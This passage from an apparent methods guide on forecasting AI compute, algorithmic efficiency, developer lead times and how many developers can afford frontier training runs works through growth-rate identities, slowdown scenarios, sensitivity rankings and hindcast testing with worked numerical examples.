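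### Making the rates fit together

Training compute equals spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so a modeller can choose only two of the three growth rates freely. If compute grows 4x a year and FLOP per dollar grows 1.49x, spending must grow 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7x. A simulation that drew all three rates independently would include impossible cases, such as 6x growth in compute from 2x growth in spending and 1.2x growth in FLOP per dollar.

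Which two to choose depends on what developers decide in the model. Better chips make a training run cheaper if developers fix its size, and larger if they fix their budget. In the example, they fix the size, so chip progress affects costs but not the lead.

Algorithmic efficiency needs similar care because many estimates of it come from dividing total progress by compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, for example, gets 3.5x by dividing 13.7x total growth by 3.9x growth in training compute. If compute had grown 5x, the efficiency estimate would be only 2.7x. Combining 5x for compute with 3.5x for efficiency would give 17.5x and count part of the growth twice.

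The lead-time formula depends only on the product of the annual growth factors for compute and algorithmic efficiency. If that product is 13.7x a year, a leader with twice the follower's compute is 3.2 months ahead, however the growth divides between compute and algorithms. When a model uses only the product, estimating the product directly is safer.

Errors in the estimates of the two past rates therefore tend to offset each other, but the rates themselves may rise or fall together in the future. If algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as the same paper assumes, it will also slow when growth in compute slows. With the example's ranges, effective compute grows between 5.2x and 28x a year if the two rates are independent, and between 4.4x and 33x if their correlation is 0.5.

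The modeller must also decide how much progress all developers share. Mertens and colleagues separate a model's performance into the effects of its training compute, its release period, its developer and everything else. The effect of the release period measures shared progress, which cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between their earliest and latest periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5x a year.

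The method gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole two and a half years, so it can show that a developer was more efficient than others on average, but not that it was improving faster. Any faster improvement is counted as unexplained variation, along with the fortyfold differences between a single company's models.

The example therefore gives both developers the same growth in efficiency but lets their starting levels differ. The leader's algorithms may be anywhere from half to twice as efficient as the follower's, with equality as the median. This range is a judgement, and it is much narrower than the differences Mertens and colleagues found across all models because they found that such differences matter less at the frontier.

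### How errors build up

A small difference between estimates of yearly growth compounds into a large one. Over four years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 256, while growth of 6x multiplies it by 1,296, which is about five times (1.5^4) as much. The two published growth rates for training costs, 2.4x and 3.5x a year, multiply costs by 33 and 150 over the same period.

We can extend the example to more competing developers, each able to spend half as much on a single run as the one above it: $5 billion, $2.5 billion, $1.25 billion, $625 million and so on. If a frontier run costs $1 billion today, three developers can pay for one. If all their budgets grow 2.5x a year, in four years the four richest will be able to spend $195 billion, $98 billion, $49 billion and $24 billion on a run.

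| Growth in the cost of a frontier run | Cost after four years | Developers that can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4x a year | $33 billion | 3 |
| 2.7x a year (from the identity) | $52 billion | 2 |
| 3.5x a year | $150 billion | 1 |

The choice between two published growth rates therefore determines whether the model has three competitors or a monopoly. In this example, each doubling of the cost relative to budgets removes one developer. If budgets also grew 3.5x a year, three developers could still pay.

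The model can also produce an impossible result. If compute grows 6.4x a year and chips improve 1.49x a year, a frontier run would cost $340 billion after four years. Even the leader couldn't pay that, so no developer could do the run. With these budgets, the leader can sustain training compute growth of at most 5.6x a year over the four years, and a model should apply that limit to every path.

If developers only needed to match today's frontier, the count would include all of them. At the example's rates for chips and algorithms, doing so would cost about $2.5 million in four years, which every developer could afford.

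### When a limit binds

Even the $195 billion budget is unrealistic. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the leader would need almost $2 trillion a year for R&D compute alone. Limits on money and chips would slow growth before then, so the model should let the growth rate change over time.

Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. Much of the capacity for the next two years is therefore already planned or under construction, which makes the third year a natural point for a slowdown to begin. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the capacity of the largest site will have grown only about 2.2x a year from late 2026. However, Epoch says its main trends appear set to continue through 2030, so the slowdown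 is a scenario to test against that forecast.

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year for two years and then 2.5x. Over four years it grows 100-fold instead of 256-fold. For a leader that still has twice the follower's compute, the lead changes as follows:

| Period | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 4x | 3x | 3.3 months |
| Later, if algorithms are unaffected | 2.5x | 3x | 4.1 months |
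| Later, if algorithms slow in proportion | 2.5x | 2.1x | 5.1 months |

If only the follower runs into the limit, it falls further behind. Suppose the follower's compute grows 2.5x a year while the leader's continues to grow 4x. After two years, the leader has five times the follower's compute, and the follower would need almost ten months to reach the level the leader had at that date.

The slowdown also has to apply to both costs and budgets, because slowing only costs would overstate the number of competitors. With the slowdown, a frontier run would cost about $20 billion after four years instead of $52 billion. Four developers could pay for it if budgets kept growing at the old rate, but only three could if budget growth slowed to match the new growth in costs.

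### Which inputs matter most?

Published forecasts often depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the sensitivity of compute-based models "extreme". Modest changes in the assumed efficiency of the human brain can shift some predictions by decades. The review finds that the results of a 2023 model of AI accelerating its own development depend mainly on how quickly and completely AI can automate research.

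Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows how to rank a model's inputs by how much they contribute to uncertainty about the outcome. Tadepalli models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in compute or human researchers. In a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every uncertain input at random many times, acceleration sustains itself in 49% of cases. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs instead would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine, so measuring either group alone would not resolve it.

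In Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of large models, the share of training compute that goes to the largest run may matter more than the growth rate of compute, which is the most debated input. In their illustration, if the largest run takes 5% of all training compute instead of 50%, there are ten times as many models in each size class. Raising the weight on the faster of their two compute growth rates from 10% to 50% only increases the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 from 150 to 195.

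The shape of a distribution can matter too. Kumar and Manning sample the largest run's share from a range of 5% to 50%, with smaller shares more likely. Making every share in that range equally likely lowers the median for 2028 from 165 to 137.

The table shows what happens in the two-developer example when one input moves from the bottom of its 90% range to the top while the others stay at their medians. The number of developers is the number that can pay for a frontier run in four years.

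| Input | Median | 90% range | Lead in months | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's algorithms relative to follower's | 1 | 0.5–2 | 0 to 6.7 | no effect |
| Leader's compute relative to follower's | 2 | 1.33–3 | 1.4 to 5.3 | 5 to 2 |
| Yearly growth in shared efficiency | 3x | 1.5x–6x | 4.6 to 2.6 | no effect |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4x | 2.5x–6.4x | 4.1 to 2.8 | 5 to 0 |
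| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | 1.49x | 1.1x–2.1x | no effect | 1 to 4 |
| Yearly growth in budgets | 2.5x | 1.9x–3.3x | no effect | 1 to 4 |
| Cost of a frontier run today | $1 billion | $0.5–2 billion | no effect | 3 to 1 |

For the count of developers, the second row changes the ratio between every pair of neighbouring rivals. The ranges for budgets and today's cost are assumptions. The range for relative compute is slightly narrower than the uncertainty in a ratio of two of Epoch's capacity estimates.

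This model is simple enough to solve without random draws. If the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution and the inputs are independent, the lead is shorter than T years whenever this quantity is negative:

**ln(leader's compute / follower's) + ln(leader's efficiency / follower's) − T × ln G**

A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so the probability can be calculated directly. The median lead is 3.3 months, with a 90% range from −0.5 to 8.1 months. The lead is negative, meaning the follower is ahead, in 8% of cases.

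By a linear approximation, the leader's algorithmic advantage accounts for 69% of the variance in the lead, its compute advantage for 24%, and the two growth rates for only 8% combined (the shares are rounded). When two developers are this close, better measurements of their relative positions help far more than better measurements of the trend. The growth rates matter more when the gap is large. If the leader has ten times the compute, it is about 11 months ahead, and the growth rates account for almost half of the variance.

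The ranking is completely different for the number of developers who can pay for a frontier training run. If each developer's budget is half that of the developer ranked above it, and fractions of a developer are counted, growth in training compute accounts for 52% of the variance, FLOP per dollar for 24%, budget growth for 16% and today's cost for 7%. At least two developers can pay in about two-thirds of cases. In a fifth of cases not even the leader can, so a full simulation would have to apply the ceiling on compute growth.

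Developers are uncertain about these inputs too, and a model in which they choose their spending has to represent their uncertainty separately from the modeller's. Running such a model a thousand times with different growth rates represents the modeller's uncertainty, but the developers in each run may still know exactly what will happen. *GATE* has an optional setting in which the investor doesn't know how much compute automation requires and learns over time. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. Averaging over runs with perfect foresight would leave out that effect.

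### Testing the method and reporting the result

A good fit to past data doesn't show that a method can forecast. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested their method by hindcasting, which means pretending to be in the past and forecasting years that have already happened. For each of 53 technologies, they estimated the trend from five yearly changes and forecast every later year they could, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

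Such forecasts overlap, so they contain less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. A shock in 2022 affects the errors of forecasts made in 2019, 2020 and 2021. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which uses the same procedure, accounts for this dependence between errors for a single technology. It generates artificial data from the model, makes the same overlapping forecasts, and checks whether the real errors look like the artificial ones.

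AI's history is too short for many such tests, but even one can be informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues extended the capability trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when reasoning models spread. They chose that date as the hardest case for their method.

A similar test applies to the example's range for compute growth. The frontier trend available in mid-2020 overstated yearly growth by a factor of about 1.5 up to GPT-4 and about 1.6 up to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The example's range allows errors of up to a factor of 1.6 in either direction, so it would have covered GPT-4, with Gemini at its edge. A range as narrow as Epoch's current interval, which allows errors of a factor of about 1.2, would have missed both. Both forecasts start from GPT-3 and cover mostly the same years, so they amount to little more than one test.

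The final step is to report each conclusion with the assumptions that would overturn it. In the example, the lead is shorter than a year in more than 99% of cases. If the possible difference in algorithms is fourfold in either direction instead of twofold, the share is still 96%. The same change lowers the probability that the leader is ahead at all from 92% to 79%, so that conclusion is weaker.

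Other results are too fragile to use. The lead exceeds three months in only 56% of cases, so a policy that needs three months' warning can't rely on it. Varying compute growth alone changes the number of developers that can afford a frontier run from none to five. A modeller studying how the number of rivals affects safety should run the model separately for one, two, three and five developers, rather than use a single number from the cost trend.
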